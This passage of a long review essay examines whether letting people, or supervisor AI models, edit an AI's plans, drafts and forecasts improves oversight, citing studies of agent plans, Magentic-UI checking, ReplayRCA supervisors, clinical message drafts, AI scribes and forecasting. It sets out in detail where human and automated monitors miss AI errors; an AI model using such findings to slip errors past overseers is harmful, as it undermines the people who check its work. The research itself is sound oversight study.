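In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), people could edit an AI's plan line by line, whereas the pilots either took the computer's route or made another. The agent used GPT-3.5, which was already old when the study appeared. It wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment, such as setting an alarm or booking a flight.

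The 248 participants, recruited online, each worked on six everyday tasks. They were split into four groups, one for each combination of whether they could edit the agent's plan and whether they could respond to its actions. Half could rewrite, add, delete or split steps in the plan, while for the other half the agent used its plan as it stood. Separately, half could respond to each action before the agent carried it out. They could approve it, reject it with a comment and have the agent try again, or specify a different action as a counterproposal. The other half had to accept whatever the agent did.

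The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the plan covered the whole task with all the necessary details. They had chosen three tasks where the agent's plan was correct and three where it wasn't.

| Task | Original plan | Edited by people who could not change actions | Edited by people who could also change actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Pay off a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
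| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Change an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Book two flights | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Editing made all three correct plans worse on average. Part of this drop comes from the rating scale, because a plan with the top rating can only go down. But outcomes got worse too. Among people who could not change actions afterwards, editing the alarm plan cut the share of correct outcomes from 95% to 75%.

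The results for the faulty plans are more surprising, because editing could have improved them. It improved only the plan for exchanging currency, and only slightly. That plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent skipped one of them because it carried out only one action per step. A tutorial had explained this rule, and people could have fixed the plan with an on-screen button for splitting steps. Nobody got the right outcome without editing, compared with 10% to 13% with it, so roughly nine in ten people who could edit either missed the fault or failed to repair it.

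Most people didn't distrust the faulty plans either. He and colleagues asked whether each plan would lead to a correct outcome, and counted an answer as calibrated if the person trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one with a lower rating. On average, about 50% of answers were calibrated in all four groups. Someone who trusted all six original plans without reading them would also score 50%, because three of them were correct. When people could not edit, between 3% and 21% distrusted each faulty plan. He and colleagues had expected editing to make people more critical, much as debugging does for programmers, but editing didn't improve calibration on any task and worsened it on the alarm task.

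Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They used the delete button 394 times, the add button 183 times and the split button 126 times. He and colleagues don't say which changes caused the harm, but deleting is the easiest way to lose a detail that the agent needs, and careless editors of NVIDIA's training data also tended to shorten what they edited. One participant admitted leaving most of the plans alone because "they looked fine". The plans were neatly structured and mentioned most of what the task required, which probably made the missing parts harder to notice.

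Changing actions went somewhat better than changing plans. For the trip to Japan, the original plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It got the right result 3% to 6% of the time on its own and 22% to 23% of the time when people could step in, so most results were still wrong. An itinerary on the screen is easier to compare with a request than a planned step that says to choose one. This was the only task on which control over actions clearly helped.

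When participants intervened, they often preferred to specify an action themselves, which they did 445 times. They sent the agent a comment 254 times, 91 times before it acted and 163 times after they had seen the result. Specifying an action took more work, because participants had to choose from a list and fill in the details, but it didn't depend on the agent understanding a comment.

Across the six tasks, the outcome was correct an average of 54% of the time when people controlled nothing, 47% when they could edit only plans, 53% when they could change only actions, and 56% when they could do both. The differences were not statistically significant. Both kinds of control made the work more demanding, and each lowered people's confidence in the stage they controlled. The experiment can't show how editing compares with binary review, because no participant was limited to approving or rejecting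 a plan.

### When editing does more harm than good

The damage to correct plans matters more as agents improve, because there are more correct plans to damage. Let *g* be the share of proposals that are correct. Editors repair a share *f* of the faulty ones and spoil a share *s* of the correct ones. Editing then increases the number of correct proposals only if

(1 − g) · f > g · s

which is the same as

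g < f / (f + s)

If editors repair 30% of faulty proposals and spoil 10% of correct ones, editing helps as long as fewer than 75% of the proposals were already correct. If an agent is right 95% of the time, even editors who repair half of its mistakes improve the results only if they spoil fewer than 1 in 38 of its correct proposals.

In He and colleagues' experiment, people who could edit plans but not actions rescued 10% of the currency tasks by editing. They spoiled about 21% of the alarm tasks that would otherwise have succeeded and about 6% of the flight bookings, though the drop for flights could be chance. At the alarm rate, editing would rescue more tasks than it spoiled only if fewer than about a third of plans were correct. At the flight rate, the limit would be about 62%. These rates come from different tasks, so they give only a rough idea of the size of the problem.

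The formula gives equal weight to a repaired mistake and a spoiled plan. At the online shop, however, correcting a refund that was $75 too high more than makes up for accidentally deleting an apology. An overseer who edits only the proposals that could do serious harm may therefore be useful even if she spoils more plans than she repairs.

An overseer who can only approve or reject can also mishandle a correct proposal, but the mistake is less dangerous because rejecting a correct refund leaves the customer waiting or with nothing. An overseer who can edit can change a correct refund into an incorrect one, and software that treats the edited version as final will carry it out without further checks.

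To show people what their edits will do, He and colleagues propose displaying the predicted action next to each step while the person edits the plan. Someone who deleted a line from the alarm plan could then see at once that an alarm had disappeared. They also suggest letting the agent simulate the whole task first, so that the person can see a result before deciding whether to change anything.

### Finding the error first

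An overseer can't correct an error she hasn't noticed, and errors are hard to notice in an agent's work. A computer-use agent, which operates a web browser and other software for a person, may take dozens of steps to answer one question. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three studies used records from Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that describes each step in text and saves screenshots as it works.

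In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves and could edit its plan, take over the browser, and approve or reject actions that were hard to undo. They gave it three tasks at once, and many of the results were still wrong. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Six times the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Some participants doubted other steps but let them pass. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

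The second study tested whether a better summary of an agent's steps would help people judge whether its finished answer was correct. Participants used one of three displays. A flowchart showed the sequence of actions. A written summary linked its statements to screenshots. A checklist showed each requirement of the task and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that nobody in the family would bring a guest. People caught 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the written summary and 65% with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect easier questions. When explaining their mistakes, people often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent had gone about the task in a reasonable way, and the flowchart showed little besides the agent's method.

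For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the full record, so that clicking on a requirement showed the relevant text and screenshot. They made the links and labels by hand, which a real product would have to do automatically. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary display and 77% with the new one.

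| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught no more errors with the new display, and the small gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. They found errors about 15% faster, but when they missed one, they were considerably more confident that nothing was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements caused this extra confidence. A tick meant that the requirement was met according to the agent's own record, which could be mistaken.

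These figures are uncertain because each study had 12 participants. The participants had used agents before, had been told to look for mistakes, and had about five minutes for each answer, so an employee clearing a queue of approvals at the end of the day is unlikely to do better. If she catches about half of the errors, as they did, editing can correct at most that half.

In the first study, four of the 12 participants wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent paused for approval, instead of just accepting or rejecting its suggestion. Others changed their minds once they saw what was available, for instance adding dishes to an order after reading the menu. The agent had made no error in those cases, so a rejection would have been misleading. Four participants also wanted to go back to the step where something had gone wrong, change it, and let the agent continue from there.

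### A model that can replace one action

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests overseers that are themselves AI models, in almost exactly the way that last wish describes. Its agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they answer customers, issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. The tasks contain traps, such as an outdated refund policy, two customers with the same name, or a dully titled memo that changes the rules. An automatic check compares the final records with the correct ones, down to the cent.

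Before the agent takes any irreversible action, a second model, the supervisor, sees everything done so far and the action about to happen. It can let the action proceed or replace it with another, such as a different refund amount or an instruction to open a document. It can replace only one action per run, and nobody tells it whether the run is heading for failure. It also can't pass advice to the agent, because the software discards explanations and shortens other text. The agent sees only the result of the new action and continues on its own.

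To measure whether a replacement helped, Canale and Soulis restore the shop's records to their state just before it. They then let the agent continue five times after the replacement and five times after its original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates. If the agent succeeds in all five runs with the replacement and in one of five without it, the supervisor's replacement scores 80 percentage points. They need the comparison because agents behave a little differently each time and sometimes recover on a second try.

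Canale and Soulis used 62 runs in which the agent failed consistently and mixed in 25 in which it reliably succeeded.

| Supervisor | Failing runs it intervened in | Gain on failing runs, in points | Good runs it intervened in | Effect on good runs, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 | 2 of 25 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +0.8 |
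| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | 0.0 |

Each of the 62 failing runs was continued five times, for 310 continuations in total. The best supervisor's gain is equivalent to about 141 extra successes among these, and the weakest supervisor's to about 95. On the good runs, no supervisor did more harm than good on average. In most of the needless interventions, the supervisor issued a refund or sent an email in place of the agent's own, and the agent still finished the task correctly.

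People editing plans in the study by He and colleagues did much more damage than the supervisor in Canale and Soulis's study, probably partly because the set-ups differed. The supervisor changed one action and the agent could then adapt, while people could delete several steps from a plan that the agent would follow exactly. The good runs were also unusually robust, because Canale and Soulis kept only those in which the agent succeeded in at least four of five repeat attempts.

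The supervisors were good at telling failing runs from good ones but much worse at choosing a replacement action. GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in every failing run, but most of them still failed. In 81% of its interventions, it had the agent read a document or an order rather than do the pending action properly, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. It also tended to intervene early, and the agent would read what it had missed but still make the same mistake some steps later.

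GPT-6.1 Sol did better in hindsight than live. When Canale and Soulis showed it a complete run, told it that the run had failed, and let it replace one action at any point, it gained 45.2 points on the same 62 failures, compared with 30.6 live. The other three models that took both tests showed no clear difference between them. For GPT-6.1 Sol at least, explaining a failure afterwards was easier than recognising when one change would prevent it.

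Attention may matter here, as it did for the pilots. The two best supervisors wrote roughly 59,000 and 79,000 tokens per run, nearly all of them while deciding whether to step in, while GPT-6.1 Sol wrote about 9,000. Five models are too few to establish a pattern. But a small model can do this job well, since no other supervisor scored significantly higher than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model.

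Even with hindsight, a model could spoil correct work. In one failed run, the agent had paid all the refunds correctly but left something out of the final email to the customer. Seven of the 13 models that Canale and Soulis tested in hindsight rewrote the email and raised the agent's success from one run in five to five in five. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the live supervisors, wrongly decided that a refund of €2.66 should have been €12.26. The agent succeeded in three of five runs with its own refund and in none with the new one.

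For five of the 62 failures, none of the 13 models could fix the run with a single correction. Failures that combined three or more kinds of error were among the hardest to repair. An overseer who can make several changes might rescue some of these runs, but would also have more chances to break something.

Canale and Soulis didn't test a supervisor that could only block actions, but their method could easily include one. The agent would receive a refusal instead of the action's result and would have to work out what to do next. Subtracting this supervisor's gain from the gain of one that can also replace actions would measure how much more a counterproposal helps than a plain rejection, though only for AI overseers in this one simulated shop.

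The equivalent experiment with people would have to be larger than most that researchers have run. If people who could only approve or reject caught 50% of seeded errors and people who could edit caught 65%, researchers would need about 170 independent judgments of faulty proposals in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Layton and colleagues had ten pilots in each group, and only one of the study's four cases contained a bad suggestion.

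## Whether reviewers find the errors in drafts they may edit

More than 100 health systems use AI to draft doctors' replies to patients' messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The doctor can change anything in a draft before sending it, so these messages are a good place to test whether people who may edit find the errors. Joshua Biro and colleagues ran such a test and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. As PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes it, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington each worked through 18 patient messages, editing the AI's draft replies and "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained a serious error:

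- One had a typing error in the name of a medicine.
- One gave out-of-date advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- One didn't recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One concerned a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and offered general advice about stomach viruses.

On average, the physicians missed two thirds of these errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and epocrates, a medical reference service, reports a range of 13 to 15. Only five physicians caught the error involving ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts.

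For each error, seven to nine physicians sent the draft unedited, and at least four others edited it but left the error in, like the clinic reviewer in the earlier example who rewrote a curt opening and overlooked a doubled dose. So a log showing that a physician had edited a message would have been poor evidence that she had checked it.

Medical difficulty can't fully explain why physicians missed the errors. About as many missed the misspelt medicine name, which takes no diagnostic skill to notice, as missed the possible blood clot.

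In a survey afterwards, 19 of the 20 physicians said the drafts were helpful, 18 trusted the AI's performance, and 16 said it reduced their mental workload. Fifteen thought the drafts were safe to use, although 19 had just sent at least one message containing an error. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less watchful. In ordinary use, probably fewer than four in 18 drafts contain errors, which could make doctors less watchful still. But a doctor answering her own patient knows the history and has more reason to care about the outcome.

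All 20 physicians could edit the drafts, so the study can't show whether being able to edit helped them. Nobody answered the same messages without a draft, and some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis even then. But most of them did not catch the errors despite their medical training and complete freedom to rewrite.

### Replies that stay close to the draft

An experiment at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston compared edited replies with replies written from scratch. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, used GPT-4 to invent 100 messages from cancer patients and to draft a reply to each. Six radiation oncologists first answered messages in their usual way, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send.

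The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words. GPT-4's drafts averaged 169 words, and the edited versions still had 160.

The edited replies also followed the drafts in content. Two other physicians recorded which of ten kinds of content each reply contained. GPT-4's drafts had more general education, self-care advice and instructions for what to do if things got worse than the oncologists' own replies did, and were less likely to tell the patient to come in, urgently or not. The edited replies had a mix of content that was statistically indistinguishable from the drafts and clearly different from the oncologists' own replies.

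Editing also made the oncologists agree with each other more. Chen and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.10 for replies the oncologists wrote themselves and 0.52 for replies they edited, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If they had used the drafts only to phrase their own opinions better, the edited replies should have differed about as much as the ones they wrote themselves. Chen and colleagues conclude that doctors may be adopting the model's assessment of the patient, and name anchoring as a likely cause.

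A more innocent explanation for part of this is that a busy oncologist who wouldn't take the time to write a paragraph on managing nausea may be glad to leave a good one in. According to a press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that ran the study, 58% of the drafts were acceptable without any editing. The edited replies may be better than the short replies, and their similarity to the draft doesn't count as an error.

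That explanation works less well for content missing from the drafts. Leaving in a useful paragraph takes no effort, but an oncologist who thinks a patient should come in has to add that instruction herself if the draft omits it. The study's main comparison pools all ten kinds of content, so it doesn't show how often this instruction was missing. Such omissions matter because the oncologists judged that 7% of the drafts risked severe harm, and most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the case was or failed to convey it.

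All six oncologists wrote by hand first and edited later, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. The study also had no seeded errors, so it can't give a catch rate. It does suggest a plausible reason for the misses in Biro's experiment, which is that a draft can influence what the doctor thinks the reply should be about, so that an error of emphasis no longer looks like an error.

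### Missing information in clinical notes

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the doctor then corrects and approves. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 studies of AI-assisted documentation. In the most encouraging result it reports, human review of notes made by speech recognition cut the share with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

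Speech recognition only transcribes speech, so a typical mistake is a wrong word. In one test, software transcribed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day as at least ten minutes. An orthodontist reading that line has a good chance of noticing that it makes no sense.

A scribe based on a language model also decides what to put in the note, so it can leave things out. O'Kane and colleagues report that 1.47% of the sentences in such notes were hallucinations, or made up by the model, and that 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts contained relevant information that the note omitted. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* traces these figures to a study by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences. They considered 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions serious enough to affect a patient's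 diagnosis or treatment. That comes to about 6 serious hallucinations per 1,000 sentences of notes and about 6 serious omissions per 1,000 sentences of transcript.

O'Kane and colleagues suggest that omissions are harder to spot because the reviewer has to notice what is absent. If a note says that a patient has diabetes, the doctor can compare that with her memory. If the note leaves out that the patient mentioned losing weight, there is no sentence to prompt her. She has to recall the consultation and check that each important point is in the note. Being able to edit doesn't help much with this, since people usually edit by reading the text and changing what looks wrong.

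The argument is persuasive, but there is little direct evidence for it. In Biro's experiment, about as many physicians missed the errors in the two replies that failed to recognise an emergency as in the two that contained false or misspelt information.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The physicians rated 356 drafts before correction. They answered questions about four faults and scored how much harm each could do if left uncorrected.

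| Fault in the draft | Notes with the fault | Notes where it posed a serious risk |
|---|---|---|
| Left out something the physician would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Contained something nobody had said | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Wrongly included or misattributed something from the conversation | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Showed possible bias against a group of patients | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Physicians can evidently find omissions when a form asks them to look for some, and these physicians typically received the form within four hours of the visit. But the table counts only the faults they noticed, so the true number of omissions is probably higher. If the scribe left out a patient's mention of fatigue and the physician had forgotten it too, the note would have counted as complete. The physician would also miss that omission in an ordinary review.

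Taylor and colleagues also obtained editing records for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes untouched. The study didn't check the final notes for errors, so these figures don't show whether physicians corrected the mistakes in the drafts or only changed the style.

This gap extends beyond one pilot. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, argue that hospitals rely on doctors to catch an AI scribe's errors, but the published research mostly measures time and workload and doesn't show whether doctors catch them. They worry especially about trainees, who can approve a fluent draft without deciding what mattered in the consultation and why, as they would have to if they wrote the note themselves. They propose teaching review as a skill, using simulated consultations and notes with planted errors, and having trainees regularly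 write notes without AI.

The order in which reviewers work may matter as much as their skill. A doctor who jots down the main findings before opening the AI scribe's draft can check the draft against her list and notice more easily if a finding is missing. But making the list would take some of the time the scribe was supposed to save.

### When editing takes longer than writing

Doctors use drafts to save time, but careful checking takes time. If checking and correcting a draft takes as long as writing a reply, a busy doctor can save time only by checking less, which can make the replies less safe.

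In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) measured how long replies took at a large hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands. For each message, clinicians could start from GPT-4's draft or from a blank reply. They sent 919 replies over 16 weeks. They opened the draft for 529 of them but kept almost none of its wording in 302 of those, so only about a quarter of all replies made real use of a draft.

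| How the clinician replied | Time before starting the reply | Time writing or editing | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank reply | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Opened the draft and discarded nearly all of it | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |
| Opened the draft and kept at least some of it | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |

The figures are medians, so the first two columns don't add up to the third. Clinicians who kept some of the draft spent less time writing but took longer to start, which cancelled nearly all of the gain. Total time with a usable draft differed from total time with a blank reply by only four seconds, which could easily be chance. The edited replies were longer (54 words against 34), so patients may have got more for the same effort. Clinicians chose which messages to answer from a draft, so they may have picked the ones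 that suited it, and a comparison using randomly assigned drafts could give a different result.

Other hospitals have had similar experiences. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and finds that, in real use, few clinicians adopted the drafts, nearly all drafts needed editing, and time savings were inconsistent. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) finds that staff at a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered, which gave staff more to read.

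*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), a Dartmouth College news release about an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, warns that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would spend writing. The underlying paper did not measure time, and nobody in it edited a draft.

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, used nearly all of the 146,000 conversations as training data. For the tests, they had several AI models draft replies to about 700 other messages and compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written without seeing it. A small language model, which agreed with human experts 96% of the time, matched the two replies sentence by sentence. They used these matches to calculate recall, the share of the clinician's reply that the draft covers, and precision,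 the share of the draft that the clinician would have wanted to keep.

On one set of 100 messages, the best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a recall of 0.43 and a precision of 0.20. If a clinician would have written five sentences, a draft with roughly these scores might have ten, two of which say something she wanted to say. She then has to write three sentences instead of five, but also has to read ten and delete eight.

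Seegmiller and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the two numbers, about 0.26, and interpret it as a 26% reduction in editing work. This assumes that deleting a sentence takes as much work as writing one. Deleting is usually quicker, but the reader first has to decide that the sentence isn't needed, so it's unclear whether the score overstates or understates the reduction.

The method also assumes that a clinician will keep editing until the draft says what she would have written without it. The oncologists in Boston instead kept almost everything. The Dartmouth score may therefore overestimate how much doctors edit, and the difference between the score and their actual editing is one way to gauge how much a draft influences them.

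There is also no single correct reply for the draft to match. When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, that reply scored 0.24, slightly worse than Gemini. Much of the estimated editing comes from differences in judgment and habit between clinicians, not from AI mistakes.

The study is more informative about what drafts leave out. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medicines in 30%, compared with 2% and 5% for three small models without special training. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI suggested adjusting her diet, while the doctor asked whether she might be pregnant. A reviewer could improve every sentence of the AI's advice without noticing that the reply needed a question. Training on preference pairs raised the share of the small models'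 replies that asked about symptoms to 29%.

The claim that editing can take longer than writing rests on the opinion of Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author. He estimates that a doctor who has to change 75% of a draft may be better off starting over, and that drafts will bring a substantial benefit once doctors change less than 30%. Neither threshold comes from data, though the team plans to measure editing time in future work. He also says colleagues save about a quarter of their time on short messages. His view fits the Groningen result, where replies took longest when the clinician opened a draft and then discarded it.

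### Having to give a reason

If the freedom to edit doesn't make people check, software can demand some other kind of effort. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested one on students in a university data science course. The students had 20 minutes to write a proposal for a data analysis, though they took only about 12 on average, and then received eight suggestions for improving it from GPT-4.1. Four were sound, and the researchers had instructed the model to make the other four flawed:

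- One recommended a made-up or misapplied theory and cited references that don't exist.
- One recommended an irrelevant source of data.
- One drew a false conclusion from the possible results.
- One recommended a structure that doesn't suit a proposal.

The students could accept or reject each suggestion but not change it, so this was binary review. The researchers randomly chose 64 of them to write a brief reason for every decision, and another 65 only had to decide.

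| | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions rejected | 19% | 14% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time, students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Median time, other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Requiring students to give a reason raised their rejection rate for flawed suggestions from 35% to 59%. Their rejection rate for sound suggestions fell slightly, though that difference could be chance.

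Making students decide on each suggestion separately did little by itself to reduce how many accepted them all. A third group could choose to accept all, some or none of the suggestions, as in many commercial tools. In that group 32% accepted everything, compared with 31% of the students who had to click on each suggestion but didn't have to explain their decisions.

These results show that a reviewer can become better at finding errors without any power to edit. Having to give a reason makes students consider every suggestion, including those they would otherwise have accepted without thinking. Editing also takes effort, but people spend it on passages that already bother them, so a false statement that reads well gets no extra attention. Biro's physicians were free to rewrite everything, but nothing made them think about a sentence they didn't already doubt.

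The students often gave weak reasons for their decisions. One accepted the invented theory because "extra evidence always nice". Of those who rejected it, only 14 mentioned that it might be false. More often, they said it contradicted their own argument or was irrelevant to it, which would have been an equally good reason to reject a real theory. Knowing the subject helped some students recognise that the theory was invented, so Tao and colleagues worry that the method will mostly help people who already know enough to judge.

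The experiment also can't separate the effect of explaining from the effect of the extra time it took. Being asked for a reason may have hinted to students that some suggestions were bad, although a hint alone would probably have made them reject more of the sound ones too. Half the suggestions were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce, so the difference between the groups is more reliable than the percentages. A doctor with dozens of messages to answer would also be unlikely to keep writing thoughtful reasons all day. Software could require them only where a mistake would be serious, such as when a reply changes a dose or tells a patient not to come in.

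### Suggestions beside an empty box

In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) describe a trial at the University of Michigan of FeedbackWriter, a program they built for teaching assistants who comment on economics essays. Each essay has to satisfy a list of criteria, such as explaining that buyers and sellers share the burden of a tax. For each criterion, GPT-4o highlights the relevant sentences, judges whether the essay meets the criterion, and suggests a comment. The comment box stays empty until the teaching assistant inserts the suggestion or writes her own comment. She can also edit the suggestion after inserting it, dismiss it, or ask for another.

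Eleven assistants used the program with 354 students. On one assignment, about half the students received comments written with the AI's help and the rest received comments written without it. The groups swapped for the other assignment. When students revised their essays, the average score rose from 47% to 69% with AI-assisted comments and from 50% to 67% with unassisted ones. After adjusting for differences between students, assistants and assignments, Lu and colleagues estimate that the AI's help added 5 percentage points, or half a standard deviation. Students did no better on a later test of the same material, and the assistants saved no time.

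Much of the benefit probably came from more thorough comments. Assistants using FeedbackWriter made 10.5 comments per first draft on the first assignment, compared with 6.6 without it, and 15.1 compared with 7.5 on the second. In earlier interviews, several assistants had realised that they sometimes overlooked mistakes in essays. The program makes omissions easier to see by reporting on every criterion in its list, including those the student never addressed. Developers of clinical software could similarly show which of the symptoms a patient mentioned are missing from the note.

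The scores need some caution because GPT-4o graded the essays using the same method that FeedbackWriter used to decide which criteria an essay had failed to meet. A student who fixed whatever GPT-4o had flagged would tend to get a better score from GPT-4o, even where a human grader would have seen no problem. Lu and colleagues had an expert check 60 essays, and the expert agreed with 84.6% of GPT-4o's judgments, which is reassuring but does not rule out this effect.

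The same check gives a rough idea of how well the assistants caught the AI's errors. If the expert was right, about 15 in 100 of GPT-4o's judgments were wrong. The assistants' final judgments differed from the AI's in about 11 in 100 cases. Even if every change corrected an error, the assistants would have missed about 4 errors in 100 judgments, roughly a quarter of the AI's errors. The share they missed is probably higher, since some of the changes must have been mistakes. The two figures come from different samples of essays, and there was only one expert, so this estimate can't replace an experiment with seeded errors.

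Lu and colleagues left the boxes empty to discourage assistants from relying too much on the AI. This may have helped, but the comparison group had no AI suggestions, so the trial measured the effect of the whole program and can't isolate that of the empty boxes. In the interviews, assistants had said they wanted to judge an essay themselves before reading the AI's suggestions. FeedbackWriter let them write their own comment first, but it showed them the AI's verdict on each criterion from the start. A trial could test whether the order matters by hiding that verdict from half the assistants until they had entered their own, then comparing how many wrong AI verdicts each half accepted.

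## What happens when people adjust an algorithm's forecasts

Edits to forecasts are easier to score than edits to letters or essay comments, where experts have to judge whether the edit helped, and they disagree. Suppose a retailer's software predicts sales of 400 kettles next month, a manager changes the figure to 450, and customers buy 430. Her change cut the error from 30 to 20. Many companies keep all three numbers for thousands of products, so researchers can calculate how much each edit reduced or increased the error. A forecast is a much simpler proposal than an email or a plan, though, because it has one right answer.

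### Why people accept a model they can change

People often refuse to use a forecasting algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even if their own mistakes are larger. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would be more willing to use an algorithm if they could edit its forecasts. Participants used nine facts about each of 20 real high-school students to predict the student's percentile rank on a maths test. A statistical model used the same facts, and participants learned that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

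In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory received $10 for an hour of experiments and could earn a bonus of up to $5. They got the full bonus if their forecasts were within 5 percentiles of the truth on average, and no bonus if they were off by more than 25. In the second study, 816 people online received $1 and could earn up to 50 cents more. Before they began, most participants had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own for all 20 students. The table shows how many chose the model, depending on how far they could change its forecasts.

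| Permitted change | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles on each forecast | – | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles on each forecast | – | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 76% | 71% |
| Any change, but to only 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |

The size of the permitted change hardly mattered. People who could move each forecast by 2 percentiles moved it by only 1.3 on average.

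In both studies, people who could make changes were more accurate than people who could not, because more of them used the model. In the third study, forecasts were off by an average of 24.5 percentiles when people relied on their own judgment, 18.2 when they used the model unchanged, and 17.9 when they used a model they could adjust by up to 10 percentiles. As a rough illustration, if 47% of a group use the model unchanged and the rest rely on themselves, the group's average error is about 21.5. If 71% use the adjustable model instead, it is about 19.8. Nearly all of that gain comes from more people using the model rather than from their edits.

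One group in the first study made no choice but saw every forecast from the model and could use it as they liked. Their final forecasts differed from the model's by 8 percentiles on average, compared with 19 for people who couldn't change the model and forecast without seeing its figures. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, which helped here because the model was more accurate than the people.

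The third study, with 818 people online, separated the effect of editing from the effect of choosing the model. In a first round of ten forecasts, the researchers randomly chose who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and who could adjust them freely. People who had to use them unchanged were significantly more accurate than those who could adjust freely, and slightly but not significantly more accurate than those who could adjust within the limit. So editing helped in the earlier studies by persuading people to use a good model. An organisation that already shows every overseer the AI's proposal can't gain much this way.

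Participants could choose their method for a second round. Among those who had been able to edit the model's forecasts in the first round, 30% chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to edit. Being able to edit may have given them more respect for the model, but they had also seen how their own changes turned out, whereas the others had made no forecasts of their own.

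None of this compares editing with ordinary binary review, in which people approve or reject each forecast separately. People who could not change the model had to decide in advance whether to accept all 20 forecasts or none.

### Repeating the experiment

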